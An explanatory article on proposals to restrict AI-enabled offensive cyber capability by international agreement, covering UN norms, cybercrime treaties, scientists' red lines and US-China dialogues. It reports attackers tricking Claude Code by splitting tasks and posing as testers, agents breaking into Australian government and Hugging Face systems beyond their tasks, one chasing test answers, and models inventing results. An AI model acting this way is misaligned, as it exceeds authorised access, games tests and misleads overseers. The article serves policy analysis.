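# Proposals to restrict AI-enabled offensive cyber capability by international agreement

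## AI systems that attack computers, and the rules states already have

Governments, companies and criminals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find weaknesses in software, and a system that finds a weakness can often help someone break in through it. Scientists, American and Chinese experts in unofficial dialogues, and some governments have therefore asked states to agree on limits. Their proposals concern offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems, or to disrupt, alter or destroy them. The proposals differ in what they would forbid, and no treaty of this kind was in force in early December 2026. States already have rules for their conduct in computer networks, but diplomats wrote most of them before AI could carry out cyberattacks. A new agreement would have to be compatible with those rules.

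### How an attack proceeds

Most break-ins depend on a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker in. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, and developing one can take a lot of effort even after the flaw is known. A defender who learns of a vulnerability can repair it, usually by installing a corrected version of the program (a patch), and the exploit then stops working on that machine. Many owners patch late or run software so old that nobody makes patches for it.

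Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research assessment shaped with help from more than 100 experts, sets out. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, in which they pick a target and look for its vulnerabilities. They then develop the means of attack and use it to get in. Once inside, they try to keep their access long enough to do what they came for, such as stealing data or destroying systems. Until recently, skilled people had to do nearly all of this by hand, and the shortage of such people limited the scale of attacks. Full automation would remove that limit and could let attackers work at a much greater scale.

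An AI cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps against or within computer networks, using tools, with little or no human direction. The definition covers both a system that a bank uses to find vulnerabilities in its own network and one that a thief uses to attack the bank. It excludes a chatbot that only explains code.

Every such agent runs on a model, which consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor customers' requests and close the accounts of those who abuse the service. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run it outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can move their work offline, beyond any oversight. This matters for any international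 rule because a government can order a company to change a model it still controls, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

### Capability, behaviour and use

A rule about a machine can govern what the machine is able to do, what it does, or what people use it for. Road law has examples of each. A country may require lorries to carry a device that stops them from going faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which limits what they are able to do, whatever the road or driver. It may require driverless taxis to stop at red lights, which governs what they do, whatever the passenger wants. It may also punish anyone who drives a getaway car, which governs what people use the car for, even if the car itself is ordinary.

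A capability limit on AI restricts what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. For example, it might bar developers from releasing a model that can write working exploits. A behaviour limit might forbid an agent to enter another party's network unless a human has approved that step, and it would cover an agent that entered by mistake. A use limit restricts what people or states may do with a system, whatever it is able to do, such as a ban on attacking hospitals.

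Inspectors can check a limit on capability by testing the model before anyone has come to harm, but such a limit also takes the tool away from defenders, who rely on many of the same methods. A limit on use lets defenders keep the tool, but enforcing it requires establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders, which is notoriously hard in computer networks. The rules that states have accepted so far mostly limit use.

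### What AI systems can do now

The evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered up to early 2026 was uneven. AI systems did best at finding vulnerabilities and writing code. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system independently found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database program. Another system placed in the top 3% of a secondary-school hacking contest but solved none of the problems in a professional one. In tasks with many steps, systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors.

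Such results are an uncertain guide to real attacks. A benchmark overstates the skill of a model that saw the test questions during training. It can also understate a model's skill. Outsiders have sometimes given a model better tools and instructions and found more cyber skill than its developer had measured before release. Bengio and colleagues were also unsure whether AI had made attacks more frequent overall, since better detection could account for part of the recorded increase.

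They were firmer on autonomy, writing in February 2026 that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself. The nearest case was an espionage campaign that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The developer said that its models did 80–90% of the work and that humans stepped in only at critical decisions.

That finding is no longer reliable. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. New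 Zealand's NCSC, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), went a little further and said that frontier AI could already find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale".

The Five Eyes warning is a forecast. The agency heads gave no figures and described no incident, so it doesn't prove that an attack without human direction has taken place. But February's finding covered only what had come to light by then, from systems that newer ones have since replaced. Treaty drafters who treated it as the limit of what AI can do would be planning for outdated systems. The agency heads cautioned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

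They advised company boards to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, retire old software, restrict who can log in to critical systems, rehearse for a breach and use AI in defence. They didn't propose any limit on the AI systems themselves.

### International law and the eleven norms

States agree, at least on paper, that international law applies to their use of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the usual UN term for computers and networks). The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 states including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted by consensus, affirms this and cites the UN Charter in particular. States must therefore respect one another's sovereignty, refrain from the threat or use of force, stay out of one another's internal affairs, and not use proxies to commit wrongful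 acts. These duties apply whatever tool a state uses, so a government that sends an AI agent into a foreign power grid is as responsible as if it had sent human hackers.

Ten years later, a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed in its *Final report of the open-ended working group* (United Nations, 2025) that the Charter applies. It added that an operation too mild to count as force may still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

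How the law applies in a given case is much less settled. The 2015 experts "noted" the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which govern conduct in war, and a later group of experts asked for more study of how and when those principles apply to information and communications technologies. The United Nations experts also warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government, and said that accusers should substantiate their accusations.

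Alongside the law, the experts recommended eleven norms of responsible behaviour. Under these norms a state should:

- (a) cooperate with others to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure;
- (b) weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible;
- (c) not knowingly allow its territory to serve for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs;
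- (d) consider how best to exchange information and help prosecute terrorist and criminal use;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not carry out or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or impairs its service to the public, contrary to the state's obligations under international law;
- (g) protect its own critical infrastructure;
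- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from its own territory;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- (j) encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share the available remedies;
- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for malicious activity.

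All eleven norms are voluntary. The experts wrote that norms do not aim to prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. Norm (f), which concerns attacks on infrastructure such as power stations and hospitals, covers only activity that already breaches a state's legal obligations. Norm (i) comes closest to arms control because it concerns the spread of tools, not just their use. But states promise only to "seek to prevent" proliferation, and nobody has defined which tools are malicious. A program that tests a network for weaknesses can be used to secure the network or to break into it.

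In the 2025 talks, members of the United Nations working group discussed AI chiefly as a threat to watch. They noted that technologies are neutral in themselves, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had made malicious activity easier, for instance by generating harmful code. They adopted no norm specific to AI and were still discussing proposals for various new norms when the group finished.

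### A permanent forum at the United Nations

The working group's successor, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism, is permanent. It meets for two weeks a year. One week is for a plenary session and the other is for two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping poorer states build up their defences. If no state objects to them, companies, academics and campaign groups may attend plenary sessions and speak, but only states negotiate and decide. AI developers therefore have a consultative role at best, although they know the most about the systems.

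The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security opened in March 2026. Delegates elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair and stressed the need to carry out existing commitments, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. At the first plenary, from 20 to 24 July, the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, as the Russian association NAMIB reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The UN disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. If states ever negotiate limits on AI in cyber operations at the UN, this forum is an obvious place to do so, though its current work is mostly on existing norms and how to implement them.

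### The cybercrime treaties

Binding rules already exist for computer crime. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention requires each party to make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". Article 7 of the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime uses almost the same words, at least in the draft on the Cyber Policy Portal. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

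The UN Cybercrime Convention isn't in force yet. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States has not signed. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam as the three that have ratified, and China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Iran and North Korea among the signatories (*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

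Several of those signatories regularly face accusations of hacking other countries, but these two articles do not restrict a state's own operations. They require each state to make the conduct a crime under its domestic law and to prosecute the people who commit it. An intelligence officer who hacks a foreign ministry with authority under his own country's law is not acting "without right" under that law. The country he attacked may still charge him under its own statutes, but that case would be against him rather than the state that sent him.

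The UN Cybercrime Convention can already cover crimes that people commit with AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, explain that its drafters kept the wording technology-neutral, so using AI does not turn an act into a new kind of crime. China and Russia nevertheless want a supplementary protocol with further offences. China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's much longer draft covers the criminal use of AI among many other things. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have urged restraint. The UK, for example, wants states to first establish that existing treaties leave a real gap. Such additions would widen the list of crimes for which states prosecute people, but they wouldn't restrain a government's own cyber forces.

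### Possession of cyber weapons

No treaty limits the possession of cyber weapons. The UN texts do not say this directly, but it can be inferred from what states recorded in them. In 2015 and 2025, states noted that a number of states were developing ICT capabilities for military purposes, but did not call on anyone to stop. The United Nations working group expressed concern about the growing market in ready-made intrusion tools. It also stressed that governments could use such tools lawfully and that any response to that market should not deprive states, particularly developing countries, of access to tools for lawful purposes. Members discussed whether existing law has gaps and left open the possibility of further work on new binding obligations, "if appropriate".

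So a state can collect vulnerabilities, build exploits, train a model to break into networks and rehearse with it on its own machines without breaching these texts. It risks a breach only when it uses the model against someone else.

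## What scientists and unofficial US-China dialogues have called for

Existing texts leave states free to build cyberattack tools, so limiting AI systems that serve this purpose would require new measures. Most of the people calling for such measures are computer scientists, former politicians and foreign policy scholars. Some want red lines, which are limits on AI capability, behaviour or use that all states would treat as absolute. Others want procedures, such as testing models before release or a hotline between armed forces.

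### Forbidding the ability to attack

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 people signed its statement. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and some British government officials also signed.

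IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines. The one on cyberattack is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Another is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The statement counts creating a new AI system of similar or greater ability as copying. An attack agent that could copy itself to other people's machines would spread much like a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person starting each copy.

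Both are capability limits, and the signatories made no exception for armed forces or intelligence services. They also wanted no system to seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its designers and regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The last rule supports the others, because a test for attack skills is unreliable if the system can hide them.

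To enforce these lines, governments would immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let them know what existed within their borders and stop its distribution. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The signatories set no date for an agreement, but they wanted testing methods to be ready before any system came close to a line.

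The scientists proposed the red lines because they thought unsafe AI might bring catastrophic or even existential risks within their lifetimes, through misuse or loss of human control. They pointed out that scientists and governments had worked together across the Cold War divide to avert nuclear disaster. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the officials as enthusiastic, but that is weak evidence of what their government will sign.

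The next two dialogues focused less on cyberattacks. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" that urgently needed international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

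### A deadline for governments

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the most signatures of these efforts. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. They included Bengio, Hinton and Yao, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and some developers of AI systems, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

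They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and have it operational, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text they signed doesn't name any specific red lines. The organisers say that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together, and they offer only examples, which individual signatories may not endorse.

Their example for cyberattack is a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. At a minimum, it would cover three things:

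- tools that let a novice trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords;
- agents that carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure by themselves;
- the discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities at a pace that systematically outruns patching.

The organisers list this as a limit on behaviour, but it forbids releasing an agent that has certain capabilities. A company or a military cyber command could build such an agent and keep it under control without violating this limit, so the example is much milder than the Beijing line. The item on patching is also odd, because whether a model crosses that threshold depends partly on how fast defenders work. The same model could be acceptable in a country that patches quickly and forbidden in one that doesn't.

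The organisers' example on self-copying is close to the Beijing statement. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

They argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and they cite the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. They chose 2026 because they expected effective action to become harder, and they mention an expert forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI systems that can spread by themselves on the internet.

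The deadline was never very realistic. The signatories had asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' own plan was only to start talks by then. They suggested that the General Assembly might pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing states might launch them with a ministerial statement. In early December 2026, states had no such agreement.

The campaign also held workshops with diplomats and researchers. One was part of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, which met in London on 4 December 2025 and drew 140 people, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The campaign counted 76 experts from 16 countries there. Its organisers report that participants at every workshop independently identified the same six kinds of unacceptable risk: offensive cyber capability, help with weapons of mass destruction,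 loss of control, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Agreeing that offensive cyber capability belongs on this list is much easier than agreeing on a rule about it. The workshops' conclusions may also not have been fully independent, since the same campaign convened them all.

### Keeping the ability away from criminals

Participants in the fifth IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, treated cyberattack as the most urgent danger. The series' four founders all attended: Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the resulting statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

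The London signatories were worried about non-state attackers, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, because AI lowers the skill they need and raises the harm they can do. They wrote that some leading systems could already carry out operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. They expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain certain state-level attack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely.

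The signatories gave no calculation for the one-year forecast, but it is consistent with a warning two months later from the heads of the Five Eyes agencies, which also gave a timescale of months. Their own figures for what is at stake are even less precise. The English version gives trillions of dollars and millions of lives, but the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

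They proposed a procedure for releasing the capability rather than a ban on it. In outline, governments and developers would agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that crossed a threshold would go through testing before release, and the developer would delay wider availability if the results warranted it. Meanwhile, defenders whose credentials the developer had checked would get early access so they could repair the vulnerabilities the model found. When the developer opened the most capable models to more customers, it would verify their identity and monitor for misuse. This is a form of trusted access, in which only users whose identity and defensive purpose have been checked can use a model's strongest cyber functions.

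Most of this procedure stops working for an open-weight model once it is released, because the developer no longer controls the copies. The signatories recognised that such releases are irreversible and said that delaying them is especially important. But they also said that delays need not be permanent, and didn't explain what should happen if the danger outlasts the delay.

The London signatories also asked the leading AI jurisdictions, above all the United States and China, to build their own capacity to test models and to share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another. They would welcome cooperation between developers and Interpol. They said governments should urgently protect critical infrastructure, and should pay to replace old systems and rewrite code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

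The signatories say the thresholds for testing and delay should be "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Governments and developers would set those thresholds, so the compact could be an agreement between states or equally a set of domestic contracts or statutes. The only things the signatories clearly ask of states as a group are to recognise a common threat and commit to prevention.

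The two language versions also differ on who counts as a non-state actor. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote covers actors without government authorisation. Governments use private hacking firms, and one under contract to an intelligence service might well fit the English definition but would not fit the Chinese one. Negotiators would have to choose between the two.

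### From prohibition to managed release

Between Beijing in 2024 and London in 2026, the scientists went from seeking to forbid a capability to seeking to manage its spread. They first held that nobody should have a system able to carry out a seriously harmful attack by itself, but later called on developers to test systems with advanced attack skills, hold them back for a while and then supply them to vetted users. Some people signed both texts.

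The London group kept parts of the Beijing position. The Beijing signatories had already wanted to prevent the most dangerous technologies from spreading, and the London group still relied on capability thresholds, although crossing one now led to a test and perhaps a delay. The London group also did not withdraw the earlier red lines, and it named loss of control over autonomous systems as a future risk. The positions differ partly because the Beijing scientists were considering AI systems that act on their own, while the London group was considering people who use AI to carry out attacks.

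Still, the change goes further than the subject requires. The London signatories also discussed biological weapons, and asked developers of open-weight models to study and introduce ways of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, so that models would never learn it. They made no such request about cyberattacks and didn't say why. A likely reason is that a model can be useful without knowing most of virology, whereas one that has learned to write and repair code has learned much of what an attacker needs. Timing probably mattered too. The signatories said leading systems could already do much of what a ban on capability was meant to prevent. A new ban would also have applied to products that defenders were using.

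### Human control over military attacks

Criminals are an easy subject for rival governments to discuss because neither side has to give anything up. Americans and Chinese have also discussed attacks by their own states in Track II dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts from rival states meant to inform their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run such a dialogue on AI since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a summary of a podcast about these talks, attributes their survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and says that participants can explore emerging issues before governments have fully developed their positions.

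This agenda has also included misuse by non-state actors. Members of both delegations wrote about it in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, and the two institutions discussed it again in Munich in February 2026, according to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua collection on the subject (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026).

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, each proposed steps for both governments on the conduct of their armed forces. Their papers came out shortly before an expected summit. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that May to open official talks on AI.

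Both authors feared a misunderstanding between nuclear powers. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which one country's AI system interferes with another's nuclear command network, leaving the second government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the targeted government would struggle to tell any of these from a deliberate strike.

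Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. This behaviour limit would still allow an officer to order an AI agent into those networks. It also governs only the start of an attack, and an agent can malfunction or exceed its instructions after a human has properly launched it.

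Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. The first red line builds on a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jiang asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Such a definition might also fix the weakness in Sisson's rule, if it required a person to supervise the attack after ordering it.

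He also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose one country's defensive system automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other country reads the response as an attack and retaliates. With a hotline, the first government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That delay is a serious problem for a proposal meant for crises that last minutes. A new line would help only if Beijing let the officer on duty answer and speak before the leadership had met. As of mid-September,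 neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals.

Another idea, which American officials favored according to anonymous sources, was for AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop AI-linked attacks before they spread. Stan (2026) reported in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* that a more specific version of this idea was also circulating, and connected it with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

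### The requests compared

The table sorts the main requests by the kind of rule each would create. For the red-lines campaign, it lists the organisers' examples, which the signatories did not formally adopt.

| Source of the request | Addressed to | What it asks on cyberattack or copying | Kind of rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Governments and developers | No system able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously | Capability limit | None |
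| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Governments and developers | No system able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Capability limit | None |
| Red-lines campaign, September 2025 | Governments | No uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Use limit on whoever releases the agent, triggered by capability | End of 2026 |
| Red-lines campaign, September 2025 | Governments | No development or deployment of systems capable of replicating themselves without authorisation | Capability limit | End of 2026 |
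| London dialogue, April 2026 | Governments and developers, especially in the US and China | Testing before release, delay, access controls and threat sharing | Procedure, partly triggered by capability | None, though the signatories expected the threat within a year |
| Sisson, September 2026 | US and China | Only humans may initiate AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure | Behaviour limit | None |
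| Jiang, September 2026 | US and China | No autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems; protections for energy, finance and healthcare | Behaviour limit for nuclear command; possibly a use limit for the rest | None |
| Jiang, September 2026 | US and China | A military hotline for AI incidents | Procedure | None |

The Beijing red line on cyberattacks would restrict the leading cyber powers the most, because it would bar their own forces from keeping an AI agent that could do serious damage by itself. The London procedure covers criminals and commercial releases, so a government could follow all of it while training attack models for its own use. Sisson and Jiang's proposals would restrict governments directly, but mainly by limiting how much they delegate to AI. Their rules on nuclear command systems would still allow an attack that a human had ordered and controlled.

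## What a ban on autonomous cyberattack would forbid

The IDAIS statement from Beijing has one sentence on cyberattack: no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The scientists who signed it defined none of these terms, which is normal for a statement from a two-day meeting. Diplomats would have to define them all in a treaty, and their definitions would determine whether it banned models that companies already run or only more dangerous future ones.

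### "Able to"

Under the signatories' red line on power-seeking, no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly, so a system crosses that line only by acting. The red line on cyberattack uses the words "able to", so a system crosses it by having the capability, even if it never carries out an attack. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* also describes the statement as a call to prohibit the development of such systems.

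A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack depends on the safeguards around it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them, so the same model may be harmless in a customer's hands and dangerous once its developer removes the filters. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model with such safeguards switched off. If a treaty limited what the product could do as sold, a developer could comply by adding a filter, but attackers have bypassed filters before. If it limited what the model could do without safeguards, evasion would be harder, but the treaty would cover many more models.

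The sentence also doesn't specify the target. Breaking into a neglected server takes much less skill than breaking into a bank whose security team is watching, so a system may be able to do only the first.

### Measuring autonomy

The best-documented case for testing what "autonomously" would cover is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

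The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. The copies scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

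One way to measure autonomy is by the share of the work that the model does. Anthropic estimated this share at 80–90%, based on the pace and volume of requests. Its two worked examples allow a rough check based on time. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the model accounts for between 86% and 99% of the combined time.

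A share like this is easy to state, but it counts every step equally. The person who chooses the victim and approves the break-in does very little of the work but makes most of the important decisions. A state could also meet any percentage limit by having staff click through trivial steps.

Another measure is how much a person fixes at the start. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, proposed a scale for this, using an attack on military fuel supplies as their example:

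- Level 1: the person specifies the target, the method and every step.
- Level 2: the person names the target and the type of method, and the system picks the technique.
- Level 3: the person names a particular computer, and the system picks the method.
- Level 4: the person names an area, such as one military installation, and the system picks the computers within it.
- Level 5: the person states only an objective, such as disrupting a whole logistics network, and the system picks everything else.

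An inspector could determine the level from the instructions without judging how clever the system is. The Chinese group's operators named a target organisation and the model found the computers inside it, which seems to be Level 4. However, as Saito and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can disguise a Level 5 goal by splitting it into several narrower-looking instructions, and someone who runs an agent on their own machine leaves no log for a platform to inspect.

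A third measure is who approves the damaging step. In the 2025 campaign, people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. The campaign wasn't autonomous on this measure, although the AI did nearly all the work. But approval is easy to fake. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts at the London roundtable in December 2025 warned that outsiders will always struggle to verify whether a person has reviewed a decision or merely "rubber-stamped" it. In Anthropic's example, the operator may have spent as little as two minutes on the decision to break in.

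The words "able to" make approval matter even less. If the attack would still have worked without the approval step, the system was already able to act autonomously. It's unclear whether the attack would have worked that way. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was describing a model from 2025.

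### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was working on a research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It found a way to make the portal's server run its commands without an account or password, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. It also wrote a small test file on the server and read it back.

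OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken credentials or kept its access. It also linked the activity to websites and systems of two state bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident".

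Several similar cases came to light that summer and autumn:

- In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped the closed environment of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as reported by Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The agent was after the answers to the test, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.
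- Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.
- In nine of AISI's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Here AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, as was then its standard practice.
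- Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as getting around a fee to reach data or submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged their impact minimal.

At least for break-ins, these cases overtook the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding of February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

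Any rule about what agents do would depend on someone noticing violations, and the developers were slow to find some of these cases in their own records. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions" of runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million.

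### The definition used for autonomous weapons

A common definition of an autonomous weapon is a system that selects and engages targets without human intervention. The Future Society's summary of the London roundtable contains a similar definition, which covers systems that attack "human targets without specific human authorization".

A cyber agent fits this definition awkwardly. Its targets are computers rather than people, so the London variant excludes it. If negotiators rewrote that variant to cover computers, they would still have to decide whether "selecting a target" means choosing an organisation or choosing a machine inside it. In the 2025 campaign, humans chose the organisations and Claude chose the machines. "Engage" is also hard to apply, because a missile strikes once, whereas an agent scans, logs in, looks around and copies files over hours or days, and the harm may come at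 the end or not at all.

A definition based only on the absence of a person also covers very simple devices. A landmine selects and engages its victim without human intervention, and so, in a sense, does an ordinary worm. Saito and colleagues separate these from AI agents by asking who made the decision. A mine or worm carries out a choice that a person built into it, whereas an agent given only a goal makes its own choices after launch. A treaty about AI would need some such distinction to avoid covering all malicious software.

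The Medicare agent fits the adapted definition better than the espionage campaign does, because it picked its own target and broke in, and nobody authorised either step. Yet most people would call the spies' framework a weapon, and hardly anyone would say that of the Medicare agent, a research assistant. The definition measures independence, and these two cases suggest that the more independent system can be the one without a hostile purpose.

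### "Cyberattack" and "serious" harm

The word "cyberattack" could cover any unauthorised entry into a computer system, or only entry that disrupts or destroys something. The choice matters most for espionage, because a spy who copies files leaves the system working. States that spy on one another would presumably prefer the narrower meaning.

Under either meaning, a break-in is usually an attack because the owner has not agreed to it. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, follows the same steps as a thief. The 2025 attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools. A system that can carry out a penetration test can therefore carry out an attack, and examining the model alone will not show which it will be used for.

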